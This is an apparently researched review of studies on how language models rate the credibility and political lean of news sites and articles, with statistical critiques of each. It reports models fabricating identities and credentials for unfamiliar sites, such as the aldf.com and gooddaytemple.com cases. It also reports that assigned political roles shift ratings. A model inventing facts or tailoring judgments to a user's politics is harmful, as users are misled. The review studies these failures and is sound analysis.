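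They started from the 11,520 sites in Lin and colleagues' combined expert score. To remove inactive sites, they kept only the 7,523 that were on a September 2022 list of the 5.5 million most popular websites. For each site, they gave the model the domain name and asked for a credibility rating from 0 (very low) to 1 (very high), with a short explanation. They told the model to return −1 if it had no knowledge of the site. The prompt included no text from the site and no definition of credibility, so each model had to interpret the word as accuracy, openness or good reputation.

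The models' answers look sensible for well-known sites. All nine rated Reuters between 0.9 and 1 and described it in their explanations as reputable, reliable or respected.

### Models agree with each other more than with experts

Yang and Menczer compared the raters by rank correlation. Because some models declined to rate many sites, they first used only the 3,077 sites that all nine models had rated, 41 percent of the total. On these, two models' ratings correlated at 0.79 on average, with a range from 0.60 to 0.90. A model's ratings correlated with the combined expert score at only 0.50 on average. They also compared each model with the experts on every site that the model had rated:

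| Model | Correlation with experts, 3,077 shared sites | Correlation with experts, all sites the model rated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| o1-mini | 0.45 | 0.46 |

The second column averages 0.54, so the often-quoted 0.50 depends somewhat on the choice of sites. Larger models did slightly better within the Llama family, but progress between generations was small. GPT-3.5, an older model that Yang and Menczer tested in the same way, also reached 0.50. The low score of o1-mini, which OpenAI trained to reason step by step before answering, suggests that reasoning helps little when a model lacks the facts about a site.

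The gap between 0.79 and 0.50 means that the models have something in common that the expert score lacks. If two models each correlated at 0.50 with the experts and were otherwise unrelated, they would correlate with each other at only 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.25. A partial correlation measures how much agreement is left between two models, 1 and 2, after allowing for their agreement with the experts, $e$:

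$$r_{12 \cdot e} = \frac{r_{12} - r_{1e}\,r_{2e}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{1e}^2)(1 - r_{2e}^2)}} = \frac{0.79 - 0.25}{0.75} = 0.72$$

Most of the agreement between models is therefore unrelated to the expert score. Some of it could reflect real quality that the expert score doesn't measure, but some probably comes from errors that the models share.

Yang and Menczer suspect that the models agree because their developers trained them on much of the same text. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, offer the same explanation for a similar result. They had twelve mostly small models choose between news outlets and found that the models' rankings correlated strongly wherever models had strong preferences. But shared text cannot be the whole explanation, because two of the twelve models started from the same version of Llama and had markedly different preferences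 after different final training.

### Why 0.50 is hard to compare with the human figures

This 0.50 and the correlations between human rating schemes, which ran from 0.32 to 0.90, come from different comparisons, so they don't show that a model is about as good as a middling human rater.

The human correlations compare one organization's actual scores with another's, while the models' 0.50 is a correlation with the composite, which is based mostly on estimates. A wrong estimate would count against even a model that rated the site perfectly. The composite also includes political bias, which the models' instructions did not mention. Both differences probably make the models look worse.

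The sets of sites differ too. Any two human rating schemes had between a few dozen and a few thousand sites in common, often including many obvious fakes, and a wider range of quality raises correlations. The 3,077 sites that all nine models recognized are probably better known and more similar in quality than the full list, which would explain why GPT-4o's correlation with the experts rises from 0.55 to 0.62 when all the sites it rated are included.

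Lin and colleagues report that the human schemes, leaving out the all-or-nothing Iffy index, correlate with the composite at 0.67 or higher. This is not a fair standard for the models either, because the published composite is built from all of those schemes except NewsGuard, and the figure includes estimated scores. A fair test would check whether NewsGuard or the model comes closer to the composite on the sites that NewsGuard has actually scored. Yang and Menczer do not report such a comparison.

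### Unknown sites and mistaken identity

Within each company's family, larger models declined to rate more sites than smaller ones did, and all the models declined more often when a site was less popular. The Llama models rated more sites than the others, but this did not reflect better information about the sites. Yang and Menczer read all nine models' answers for 200 randomly chosen sites and counted clear errors, where a model either confused the site with another organization or rated it without identifying it. Smaller models made more of these errors than larger ones from the same company, and the Llama and Gemini models generally made more than OpenAI's.

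One of the sites was aldf.com, which belongs to the American Lyme Disease Foundation. Five models confused it with the Animal Legal Defense Fund, whose address is aldf.org, and rated it between 0.8 and 1. A sixth, o1-mini, attributed it to an "American Lebanese Democratic Federation" and rated it 0.7. The other three declined to rate it, responding that the site was unfamiliar. A user could not tell from the ratings that all six models had rated the wrong organization.

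Newer models make the same kind of mistake. In *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?*, Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2026) asked two open models, Meta's Llama 3.3 and Google's Gemma 3, about recently launched sites that Media Bias/Fact Check rates low in credibility. Gemma described gooddaytemple.com as a California food charity with a four-star rating from a charity watchdog, and rated it medium. It attributed quantisophy.com to a physicist with a career in finance, and rated it high. Eldifrawi and colleagues report that both descriptions were false. Llama rated gooddaytemple.com low because it had no information about the site. That matched the expert label, but the same reasoning would also give a low rating to any good new site.

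Among the sites the nine models rated, Yang and Menczer found no clear link between a site's popularity and how well the ratings matched the experts'. This is a little surprising, since a model should have more information about popular sites. The models may have refused to rate many of the sites they had the least information about, which would have left those sites out of the comparison.

### Political lean and assigned roles

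To look for political bias, Yang and Menczer classified sites as left-leaning or right-leaning using audience scores from an earlier study by Robertson and colleagues, who had matched more than half a million Twitter accounts with American voter records. The scores ranged from −1 for a site that only Democrats shared to +1 for a site that only Republicans shared. For each of the 2,683 sites with a score, Yang and Menczer subtracted the expert rating from the model's rating. They then compared the average difference for left-leaning sites with the average for right-leaning ones.

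Seven of the nine models favored left-leaning sites by this measure. For the other two, GPT-4 and o1-mini, the difference was not statistically significant. Subtracting the expert ratings matters because left-leaning sites in the sample had higher ones, so a model that copied the experts exactly would rate those sites higher and still count as unbiased. Bunching ratings in the middle of the scale could not alone explain the result, because it would overrate poor sites and underrate good ones, which in this sample would look like a bias toward the right.

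This result measures the models' lean relative to the experts, so it doesn't establish whether the models were too hard on right-leaning sites or the experts too easy. Yang and Menczer also report the bias for most models only as a t-statistic, which is the average gap divided by its standard error. A large t-statistic means that the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but the gap may still be small. If the differences between model and expert ratings had a standard deviation of 0.2 and the 2,683 sites were split equally between left- and right-leaning, a gap of just 0.015 on the scale from 0 to 1 would be statistically significant, though few users would notice it.

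Training data could be one source of the lean. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) counted articles from 94 news outlets in three large public collections of training text. Left-leaning outlets supplied 80 to 86 percent of the articles. But 74 of the 94 outlets, or 79 percent, were left-leaning, so much of the imbalance comes from the choice of outlets. Counting an outlet's articles also does not show what other writers in the training data think of it.

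Yang and Menczer then added one sentence to the instructions, telling the model that it identified as a Democrat, a Republican or an Independent. The Republican role made all nine models favor right-leaning sites. The Democratic role made eight favor left-leaning sites, with o1-mini again the exception. As Independents, five models showed no significant bias and four still leaned left, though less than they did as Democrats. Without a role, the models' ratings were closest to those they gave as Independents and furthest from those they gave as Republicans.

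In every model, the Independent role also brought the ratings closer to the experts' than the default instructions did. Averaging the ratings from all three roles worked about as well. Neither approach brought the models close to full agreement with the experts, so political lean explains only part of the mismatch. Since assigning a role is enough to change the ratings, a chatbot that adapts to a user's politics could rate the same site differently for a Democrat and a Republican.

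### A test in Bangladesh

Prama and Islam (2025), in *Evaluating Credibility and Political Bias in LLMs for News Outlets in Bangladesh*, ran a very similar study, testing nine models from the same three companies on the country's 20 most popular outlets. The models' ratings correlated with each other at 0.72 on average and with those of local journalism experts at 0.45. Larger models again declined to rate outlets more often, while smaller ones made up more information. Six models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.3, favored outlets close to the Awami League, a left-leaning party.

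These figures are rough because they cover only 20 outlets. The 95 percent confidence interval for a correlation of 0.45 runs from about 0 to 0.74, so the result is compatible with anything from almost no agreement to good agreement. It is more useful as a sign that strong agreement between models and weaker agreement with experts are not limited to American news.

### Models compared with political camps

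*News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans* (Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt, 2026) compared three open models' credibility ratings of 47 news outlets with those of experts and of survey respondents from different political camps. The models were Llama 3.3 70B, Mixtral 8x7B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. Of the outlets, 27 were from the United States and 20 from Germany. Media Bias/Fact Check supplied the expert ratings. The team asked the models about each outlet in English and German, using two wordings, and repeated every prompt ten times.

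For credibility, the models matched the experts closely, with rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.84 for American outlets and 0.86 to 0.93 for German ones. They matched the American public much less well:

| | Experts | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.08 | −0.04 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.81 | 0.36 | −0.05 | −0.24 |
| GPT-OSS | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.14 | −0.01 |
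| Experts | | 0.72 | 0.77 | −0.47 |

The experts' ratings agree with Democrats' trust in the outlets and conflict with Republicans'. Wenzel Neves and colleagues therefore suggest that models may appear left-leaning because they follow the experts, not because they favor the left. This could explain their own results but does not explain those of Yang and Menczer, who subtracted the expert ratings and still found a lean in seven models.

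There is also a problem with the table. Three correlations among the same outlets constrain one another, since a model cannot closely match the experts, who closely match the Independents, and be unrelated to the Independents. With $m$ for the model, $e$ for the experts and $p$ for a group of the public, the lowest possible value is

$$r_{mp} \geq r_{me}\,r_{ep} - \sqrt{(1 - r_{me}^2)(1 - r_{ep}^2)}$$

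For Mixtral and Independents, this gives a minimum of about 0.31, but the reported correlation is 0.08. The figures therefore cannot all come from one set of Mixtral's ratings, probably because the team worded its question to match each survey. The models rated "factual reporting" for the comparison with experts and trustworthiness for the comparison with the public. If this explanation is right, the models ranked the outlets quite differently under the two questions, and part of the gap between the models and the public comes from the change of question.

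Models, experts and voters of all camps agreed more about outlets' political slant, where the sides are easier to recognize, than about which outlets to trust. The models' placements of American outlets from left to right correlated at 0.83 to 0.85 with the experts', at 0.72 to 0.76 with Democrats' and at 0.67 to 0.70 with Republicans'. For German outlets, all the correlations with experts and with the public were about 0.9 or higher.

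### Prompting with a rating organization's own method

Mujahid, Azizov and colleagues (2025), in *Profiling News Media for Factuality and Bias Using LLMs*, tried to get better ratings by asking GPT-3.5 a series of smaller questions about each outlet, such as whether it was for or against particular politicians and where it stood on climate change or immigration. For political bias, they also asked about Media Bias/Fact Check's 16 policy areas, using its definitions of the left-wing and right-wing positions on each. They then trained a separate text classifier on four fifths of the outlets to predict Media Bias/Fact Check's labels from GPT-3.5's answers, and tested it on the remaining fifth.

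They compared this with asking a model for the label directly, given only the outlet's name. The table shows the share of outlets for which each approach chose Media Bias/Fact Check's label out of three:

| Approach | Factuality (low, mixed, high) | Bias (left, center, right) |
|---|---|---|
| Always choosing the most common label | 57.1% | 42.7% |
| GPT-3.5, name only | 51.0% | 63.6% |
| Llama 3 70B, name only | 56.5% | 87.4% |
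| Best classifier trained on GPT-3.5's answers | 80.6% | 93.5% |

Both models did worse on factuality than a rater who calls every outlet "high". Llama 3 did very well on bias when given only an outlet's name, which is consistent with the agreement on slant in the comparison with political camps. Web text probably mentions an outlet's politics more often and more plainly than its accuracy.

When asked directly, GPT-3.5 rated factuality too strictly. It called only 53 percent of the "high" outlets high, and only 26 percent of those it called "low" had that label. A classifier trained on the correct labels for thousands of outlets can learn Media Bias/Fact Check's thresholds and correct for this strictness, so its gain on factuality does not show that GPT-3.5's judgments improved. Mujahid and colleagues used the organization's definitions only for bias, where they improved the results by one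 to five percentage points, depending on the classifier. Most of the improvement over GPT-3.5's direct answers therefore came from the other questions and from the training on labels.

Both this study and the comparison with political camps use Media Bias/Fact Check as the standard. In *Stop using Media Bias/Fact Check in research*, Ruiz Iglesias, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026) argue that it is unfit for this purpose. They describe the ratings as essentially one person's opinions, and point out that the organization says on its website that its method is "not a tested scientific method". Detailed scoring rules appeared only in 2025, after many of the ratings that researchers use had been made. Eldifrawi and colleagues, who also rely on the ratings, defend them by citing a correlation of 0.81 with NewsGuard's ratings in Lin's data. This correlation supports the overall order of the sites,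 but not the borders between categories.

### Judging sites or repeating their ratings

Media Bias/Fact Check and AllSides publish their ratings on the open web, and Lin and colleagues' combined score is free to download. All of these may well be in the models' training data. A model whose ratings match the experts' might then only be repeating them, in which case the match would not show how the model would rate a site that no expert has reviewed.

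Wenzel Neves and colleagues searched the models' explanations for the names of rating organizations. GPT-OSS mentioned AllSides or Media Bias/Fact Check in 1.8 percent of its explanations, Llama 3.3 did so in 0.04 percent, and Mixtral never did. They conclude that two of the three models had seen the expert ratings in training. These counts don't establish which models had seen the ratings, because a model can mention Media Bias/Fact Check without having learned its rating of a given outlet, and it can reproduce a rating without naming the source. Although Mixtral mentioned no rating organization, it matched the experts on American outlets slightly better than the other two models did.

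A model given only a site's name must rate it from what it learned in training, whereas an analyst reads the site. The model could have learned from published ratings, other writing about the site, or the site's own articles. The last two would let it reasonably rate a site that no one has rated, as long as the site is well known.

A fourth possibility is that models partly rate fame. In *AuthorityBench* (2026), Yao, Zhang and Bi had five small open models rank web domains by authority and compared the results with PageRank, a measure of how many important pages link to a site. Given only the names, the best model reached a rank correlation of 0.75, although each list deliberately ran from obscure sites to famous ones, which makes a high correlation easier to reach. Adding text from the page usually lowered the correlation. Models can evidently infer a lot about a site's prominence from its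 name. Prominent sites are often more reliable, but they can also publish falsehoods, and a small local paper can be excellent.

Sites launched after a model was trained can be used to test how much its ratings depend on recall. Eldifrawi and colleagues assembled 300 sites rated by Media Bias/Fact Check, including 30 launched after December 2024. When they applied Mujahid and colleagues' method to all 300, it gave the right factuality label for 85 percent, and most of the errors were among the 30 new sites. The method must therefore have been wrong about roughly three quarters or more of the new sites, and right about more than nine in ten of the others. A method that evaluated sites on their merits should not do so much worse on new ones.

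That result shows that name-based ratings depend on memorized information, but it doesn't identify that information. To test whether models repeat published ratings, researchers could ask experts to rate established sites that no organization has rated, and keep the results private until the models have rated the same sites. If the models agreed with the experts much less on these sites than on equally well-known sites with public ratings, repetition would be the likely cause. The Bangladesh study comes closest to this test, because its experts' ratings seem to have been collected for the study. The models' ratings still correlated with the experts' at 0.45, near the American figure, but the sample is too small to be conclusive.

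Another test would use sites whose published ratings conflict, such as Common Dreams. If a model's ratings consistently matched those of the rater whose ratings are easiest to find online, this would suggest copying. The strongest evidence would come from training two models that differ only in whether their training data includes pages from rating organizations, then comparing their ratings, but that would be expensive.

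### Models released in 2026

No one appears to have repeated Yang and Menczer's study of thousands of sites with a model released in 2026, but there is one small test of such a model. Eldifrawi and colleagues asked GPT-5.5, which *NewsBench* (2026) dates to April of that year, to sort 60 sites into low, medium and high credibility from its own knowledge. The sites were 20 from each Media Bias/Fact Check category. GPT-5.5 got 56 percent right, compared with the 33 percent expected from guessing.

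Half of the sites in the test had launched after December 2024, so it probably understates how well GPT-5.5 would do on established outlets. Eldifrawi and colleagues' system, which reads a site's articles without knowing its name, classified 92 percent of the same 60 sites correctly. But it had learned from Media Bias/Fact Check's labels for 240 other sites, while GPT-5.5 had no such examples. When GPT-5.5 was given up to five articles per site, in a test on the wider collection, it classified only 59 percent correctly. Much of the gap may therefore come from knowing where Media Bias/Fact Check draws the lines between its categories, which GPT-5.5 would not learn by knowing more about the sites or reading a few of their articles.

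## Models and people judging news from the page itself

A model that reads a news site's pages has more evidence than one given only the site's name, so it could in principle rate a site it has never come across. In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) gave six language models the text of news homepages and compared their verdicts with those of NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check. They also had one model and a group of ordinary people follow the same step-by-step procedure. They conclude that models often reach the experts' verdicts without evaluating sites as people do, and they call the resulting illusion of knowledge "epistemia."

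An early preprint of the study, *Decoding AI Judgment* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025), covered three models and 2,302 sites. The final paper, published in PNAS in October 2025, covers six models and 2,286 sites and adds the comparison with people.

### Verdicts on 2,286 homepages

Loru and colleagues started with 7,715 English-language sites that NewsGuard had rated. Many had shut down or blocked automatic downloads. The team removed scripts, styling and navigation menus from the remaining homepages, leaving mostly headlines and short descriptions. NewsGuard considered 1,188 of the final 2,286 sites reliable and 1,098 unreliable.

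The models all dated from 2024 or early 2025. Two came from Meta (Llama 3.1 405B and Llama 4 Maverick), and the others were GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek V3. The instructions told them to call each site "reliable" or "unreliable" based only on the page's contents, and did not define either word.

| | Preprint (3 models) | PNAS version (6 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliable sites caught | 85–97% | 85–97% |
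| Reliable sites wrongly flagged, by the worst model | 33% (GPT-4o mini) | 35% (Llama 4 Maverick) |
| Medium-credibility sites called unreliable | GPT-4o mini 75%, Llama 3.1 66%, Gemini about half | Llama 4 Maverick 77%, GPT-4o mini 75%, Gemini more balanced |

The last row uses Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings, which covered 916 of the sites in the published version. Models often put more than 90 percent of the sites it rated low or high in credibility on the expected side. The split over medium sites mostly measures how strict each model is. Media Bias/Fact Check has three levels and the models had only two, so neither answer is wrong for a medium site. Loru and colleagues instead treat the split as a sign that models do worse on borderline cases.

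A strict model's warnings are wrong more often when unreliable sites are rarer than in this sample, where they make up nearly half. Suppose a model catches 95 percent of unreliable sites and wrongly flags 32 percent of reliable ones, the rate for GPT-4o mini in the published version. About 73 percent of its warnings would be correct in this sample, but only about 25 percent would be correct in a collection where one site in ten is unreliable.

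A homepage also lacks much of what NewsGuard examines. Corrections, ownership, management and authors' details account for 30 of NewsGuard's 100 points, and sites usually put that information on other pages. Another 22 points depend on whether the site publishes false content, which a rater often can't tell without checking claims elsewhere. Loru and colleagues suggest that these gaps may explain the models' trouble with reliable sites. An expert who saw only the same stripped text might make similar mistakes, but the study did not test this.

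The models may also have recognized the outlets, since a homepage usually contains the site's name. When Loru and colleagues gave the models only the web address, Gemini's F1 score fell from 0.86 to 0.78 and GPT-4o mini's from 0.79 to 0.77. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both false alarms and misses.) The page therefore added almost nothing to the address for GPT-4o mini. Pages can still be informative without the site's name. Eldifrawi and colleagues' system did well on articles without being given the name, although it had first been trained on expert labels.

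### More false alarms on the right

NewsGuard labels sites by political orientation, which let Loru and colleagues compare the models' errors across orientations. They drew 40 sites at random from each combination of orientation and reliability, counted the errors, and repeated this 10,000 times. Among sites that NewsGuard considers reliable, the models wrongly flagged right-leaning ones as unreliable more often than centrist or left-leaning ones. The models also tended to overestimate the reliability of centrist and left-leaning sites.

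Loru and colleagues think this reflects patterns in the training text rather than a partisan preference. They think extremist rhetoric and misinformation often occur together there, so a model may confuse legitimate conservative journalism with conspiracy sites that share some of its vocabulary.

Alternatively, the right-leaning sites may have been closer to NewsGuard's cut-off. A "reliable" site can score from 60 to 100 points. If reliable right-leaning sites typically scored 70 and reliable left-leaning ones 90, a strict rater with no political lean would flag more of the right-leaning sites. The analysis used only the two-way label, so it cannot rule this out. Yang and Menczer's finding that most of their models leaned left is better evidence, because they compared the models with graded expert scores.

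The size of the gap is uncertain too. The smallest group contained only 40 sites, and drawing from it 10,000 times adds no new sites. If a model misjudged half of 40 sites, the 95 percent margin of error would be about 15 percentage points either way.

### What the keywords can reveal

The models also had to produce three lists of keywords with each verdict. "Classification" keywords justified the rating, "determinant" keywords were words from the page that supposedly decided the rating, and "summary" keywords described the page's contents. Loru and colleagues ranked the words by frequency, separately for sites the models called reliable and sites they called unreliable. They also gave each word a political score from −1 (left) to 1 (right) by averaging the orientations the models assigned to the sites where it appeared.

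Common classification keywords concerned neutrality, transparency and factual reporting for reliable sites, and included "misinformation," "conspiracy" and "bias" for unreliable ones. The determinant keywords for unreliable sites included "trump," "biden" and "deep state," while GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 often gave "local news" for reliable sites. Right-leaning words appeared almost only for unreliable sites. The summary keywords overlapped much more between the two groups, which suggests that reliable and unreliable sites cover similar topics in different ways.

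Loru and colleagues regard the keyword lists as indirect evidence that models judge sites by word associations. The evidence is weak, partly because the prompt asked for the rating first and the keywords afterward. A language model writes its answer in order, so the keywords cannot have influenced a rating that came before them. They may describe what decided the rating, or may just be words that plausibly go with it.

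Some of the keywords also repeat the verdict. A careful human reader who had checked every story on a conspiracy site would probably write "conspiracy" and "misinformation" too. The political slant of the words does not show that politics caused the verdict. If many unreliable sites in the sample lean right, right-leaning words will accompany unreliable sites however the model reaches its verdict. The lists consistently contain a few very frequent words and many rare ones, as ordinary language does.

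Editing the pages would be a better test. Researchers could delete "deep state" from a page, swap the names of Democratic and Republican politicians, or rewrite a fabricated story in the sober style of a news agency, then see whether the verdict changes. The claim about word associations would have strong support if the verdict changed when the wording did but not when the facts did.

### The same procedure for people and a model

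Loru and colleagues compared people with a chain of agents built on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, using Italian sites. Each agent was a model with a set task, and some also had tools, such as a program for downloading pages. The first agent chose five of six criteria and ranked them by importance. Two more fetched the homepage and up to two articles. Five agents then each scored the site on one criterion, and a final agent used their assessments to judge the site reliable or unreliable.

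Fifty Italian-speaking adults with no training in rating news followed the same steps. Each chose and ranked five criteria, browsed six sites, read up to two articles per site, answered a question on each criterion and decided whether the site was reliable. The session took 15 to 20 minutes, or about three minutes per site at most. People judged 37 sites, but some sites blocked the agents' downloads, so the comparison covers 27.

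The agents flagged every site NewsGuard considers unreliable, but also many it considers reliable. The participants' verdicts had no meaningful relation to NewsGuard's. Agents and people agreed strongly about the sites people rejected, but the agents also rejected 77 percent of the sites people approved. These figures suggest that the agents rejected most sites. A rater that strict will catch nearly all unreliable sites and agree with almost anyone who rejects a site, so the agreement is poor evidence of good judgment.

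Nearly all participants and agents ranked factual accuracy first. The agents consistently put transparency about ownership in their top three, but people rarely chose it and often ranked it last. People gave more weight to manipulative language and professional writing. The other two criteria were diversity of perspectives and having named, accountable authors.

This difference resembles one between laypeople and experts. In *Reliability Criteria for News Websites* (2024), researchers interviewed people and had them think aloud while judging sites. Ordinary users relied on writing style and website design more often than experts did, while experts made particular use of information about authors and professional standards. The gap between people and the model might have been much smaller if Loru and colleagues had recruited fact-checkers. However, the agents did not simply reproduce NewsGuard's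 priorities, since NewsGuard gives ownership and financing only 7.5 points out of 100.

Loru and colleagues write that people who ranked accuracy first were probably reasoning about content, while the model, which also ranked it first, was probably drawing on word associations. The experiment measured neither process. People and agents both ranked the criteria before reading the sites, so the rankings record their stated priorities, not what decided their verdicts. The human participants also approved reliable and unreliable sites at about the same rate, which makes it hard to believe they evaluated the sites carefully.

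### Epistemia and whether the mechanism matters

The PNAS paper defines epistemia as "the illusion of knowledge emerging when surface plausibility replaces verification." *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) develops the idea, arguing that language models complete patterns without forming beliefs and listing seven differences from human thinking, including experience, motivation and causal reasoning. A model could match NewsGuard on every site and still fit both descriptions, because neither depends on how often the model's verdicts are wrong.

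Public accounts of the research make stronger claims than the paper, which says that models "may rely" on word associations. A press release from Sapienza University, *The illusion of judgement in Large Language Models*, omits the "may." Walter Quattrociocchi, who led the research, goes further in *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence* (Scientific American, 2026), writing that a model "cannot represent truth in the first place." The article also describes 50 people and six models rating news sources and justifying their ratings. In the paper, the 50 people answered with scores and a yes or no, and were compared with agents running on a single model.

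Loru and colleagues did not show the models' verdicts to readers, so they did not test whether people are under the illusion that a fluently written rating has been checked.

For sites like those in the sample, a correct rating is equally useful however it was reached. Experts use shortcuts too, since a byline or a corrections page is only indirect evidence that a story is true. How a model reaches its rating matters when a site breaks the usual pattern, such as a fake local newspaper written in professional language or a careful outlet with strident headlines. It also matters when a publisher disputes a rating. NewsGuard can name a criterion the site failed, so the publisher can respond or fix the problem, but the keywords a model lists after giving a rating may have nothing to do with the real reason for it.

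A later experiment on business and health figures, not news, changed the cues directly. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, showed models a workplace chat in which four sources gave conflicting estimates, and asked for a single estimate. They varied only how one source presented its number. In some versions it described a plausible method with valid statistics, and in others the same method with impossible ones, such as a margin of error far too small for a sample of 2,400. They measured the source's influence as

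$$\text{SPI} = \frac{\hat{y} - c}{a - c}$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the model's estimate, $a$ is that source's number and $c$ is the average of the others. If the others average 82 percent, the source claims 49 percent and the model answers 60 percent, the influence is (60 − 82)/(49 − 82), or about 0.67.

When the source stood alone against the rest, Claude Opus 4.5 gave it an influence of 0.68 with valid statistics and 0.67 with impossible ones. GPT-5.4 gave it 0.58 and 0.48. Yet both models identified the impossible margin of error every time Pradhan and Goley asked them to review that claim by itself. Telling the models exactly which checks to run made some of them rely less on the impossible statistics, but those models also relied less on valid ones.

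These results support part of the epistemia thesis, since the appearance of rigor moved the estimates almost as much as real rigor. They also count against the stronger claim that models cannot tell sound evidence from unsound. Technical jargon from the wrong field had little influence, so not all scientific-sounding text swayed the models. When two open models, Qwen 32B and OLMo 3.1, saw a claim alone, Pradhan and Goley could tell from the models' internal activity whether its statistics were valid. That signal almost disappeared when the claim appeared among several sources. The models could detect the flaw but did not use this ability when combining sources, and a news homepage, with dozens of headlines, may present the same difficulty.

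Models also differ in how much they rely on surface cues. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) presented invented claims with varying numbers of supporting news reports. Two small models, Llama 3.2 3B and Phi-4, accepted far more false claims when three outlets reported them than when one did, and they ignored a note that the reports came from a single source. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the note into account. A finding about GPT-4o mini or Gemini 1.5 Flash therefore may not hold for a stronger model.

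### Scoring single articles

Models can agree closely with people when rating individual articles or broadcasts, where the text contains most of the evidence about slant. *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (2026) compared people's partisanship scores for 250 television news segments with scores from five models, using a single prompt. Scores from Grok 4.1 Fast, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite each accounted for 82 to 84 percent of the variation in the average human score, and those from Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek V3.1 each accounted for about 75 percent.

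Models can still disagree sharply about where the political center lies. Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An evaluation of LLMs for political bias in Western media*, collected about 22,000 Guardian and BBC articles from 2020 to 2024 that dealt with Russia and Ukraine or with Israel, Hamas and the Palestinians. They had DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 1.5 Flash and a version of BERT, an older and much smaller language model, label each article left, center or right. This is how the three labeled the articles about Israel and Hamas published after the war began in October 2023:

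| Outlet | Model | Left | Center | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBC | BERT | 11.6% | 42.2% | 46.2% |
| BBC | DeepSeek-V3 | 49.0% | 34.5% | 16.5% |
| BBC | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 11.5% | 83.9% | 4.5% |
| Guardian | BERT | 33.3% | 21.2% | 45.5% |
| Guardian | DeepSeek-V3 | 68.6% | 20.0% | 11.4% |
| Guardian | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 32.9% | 62.2% | 4.9% |

By these labels, the BBC's coverage leaned right, left or hardly at all, depending on the model. But all three models placed the Guardian to the left of the BBC, and did the same for coverage of the war in Ukraine. As with the expert ratings of whole sites, the models agreed more on the order of the outlets from left to right than on the cut-offs between left, centre and right.

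However, different cut-offs do not easily explain why the models show opposite trends. Both outlets moved right after October 2023 according to BERT's labels, but left according to DeepSeek's. The share of BBC articles labelled left fell from 19 to 12 percent with BERT and rose from 41 to 49 percent with DeepSeek. A researcher who used only one of these models would report a clear shift, but its direction would depend on the model.

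This study had no human ratings, so it cannot show which model was closest to the truth. Chandra and colleagues also chose not to define "left," "right" and "center," and the meaning of these words is unclear for much war reporting. For example, DeepSeek labeled a photo essay about the border between Finland and Russia as right-leaning, while the other two models put it in the center. Wessel and colleagues found that models' ratings of political bias change with the definition, so supplying one might have reduced the disagreement. Expert labels for single articles do exist, at least for American politics. *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (2026) compares models' ratings with those of in-house experts at AllSides, who labeled 9,830 articles as left, center or right.

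People who rate single articles also disagree with each other, more on some questions than on others. Eldifrawi and colleagues had three computer science graduate students assess 100 articles, with reference material for checking facts. The students' judgments of whether a headline was deceptive correlated at 0.90 on average. For propaganda, the correlations between pairs of students ranged from 0.65 to 0.85.

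Experienced editors disagreed even more in a test of editorial value, which is separate from both truth and slant. For *Public Service Algorithm*, Mel and Noir (2025) recruited 30 editors from European public broadcasters, of whom 27 took part, and asked them to rate 30 articles on depth of analysis, attention to under-reported communities, a forward-looking approach and relevance across borders. One editor's scores for attention to under-reported communities averaged 0.18, and another's averaged 3.2.

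The editors' average ratings were nevertheless fairly reliable, at 0.94 for depth and 0.75 for a forward-looking approach on a scale where 1 is perfect. Averages cancel out individual differences, so these figures say little about any one editor. If $r_k$ is the reliability of an average of $k$ ratings, the reliability of a single rating is

$$r_1 = \frac{r_k}{k - (k-1)\,r_k}$$

With ten editors per average, for instance, a single editor's reliability would be about 0.62 for depth and only 0.23 for a forward-looking approach.

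Mel and Noir then had eight models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, rate the same articles, and compared each model's five best with the editors' five best. Qwen 2.5 72B and the small Mistral Nemo each picked four of the editors' five. (Mel and Noir give the overlap as 75 percent, but four out of five is 80 percent.) The other six models picked two or three. All eight did better than random choice, which would match 0.8 articles on average. With only 30 articles, though, the ranking of the models means little. Mistral Nemo matched just two more of the editors' choices than the much larger Mistral Large.

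## The same text attributed to different sources

A model's rating of a text may depend on both its content and its source cues, which are the names of outlets, authors or countries attached to it. To measure the influence of these cues, researchers show a model the same text several times and change only the stated source.

### Statements credited to a person from China

Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, tested four models from late 2024 and early 2025: OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek's R1, xAI's Grok 2 and Mistral Large. Each model first wrote 50 short statements on each of 24 topics, such as vaccine mandates and the war in Gaza, 4,800 in all. The instructions asked for "the right position to hold". Each model then rated its agreement with every statement from 0 to 1 under ten conditions, which produced 192,000 ratings.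 In one condition, the prompt gave no source. In the others, it attributed the statement to a person, to a person from China, France or the United States, to an unspecified language model, or to one of the four models by name.

When no source was given, average agreement was above 90 percent for every combination of rater and writer. Germani and Spitale take this as evidence that models from rival countries and companies do not hold opposing ideologies. But the models were rating positions that they or similar models had just described as right, so high agreement was likely from the start. The main exception was Taiwan's sovereignty, where DeepSeek's agreement with Grok 2's statements averaged only 56 percent.

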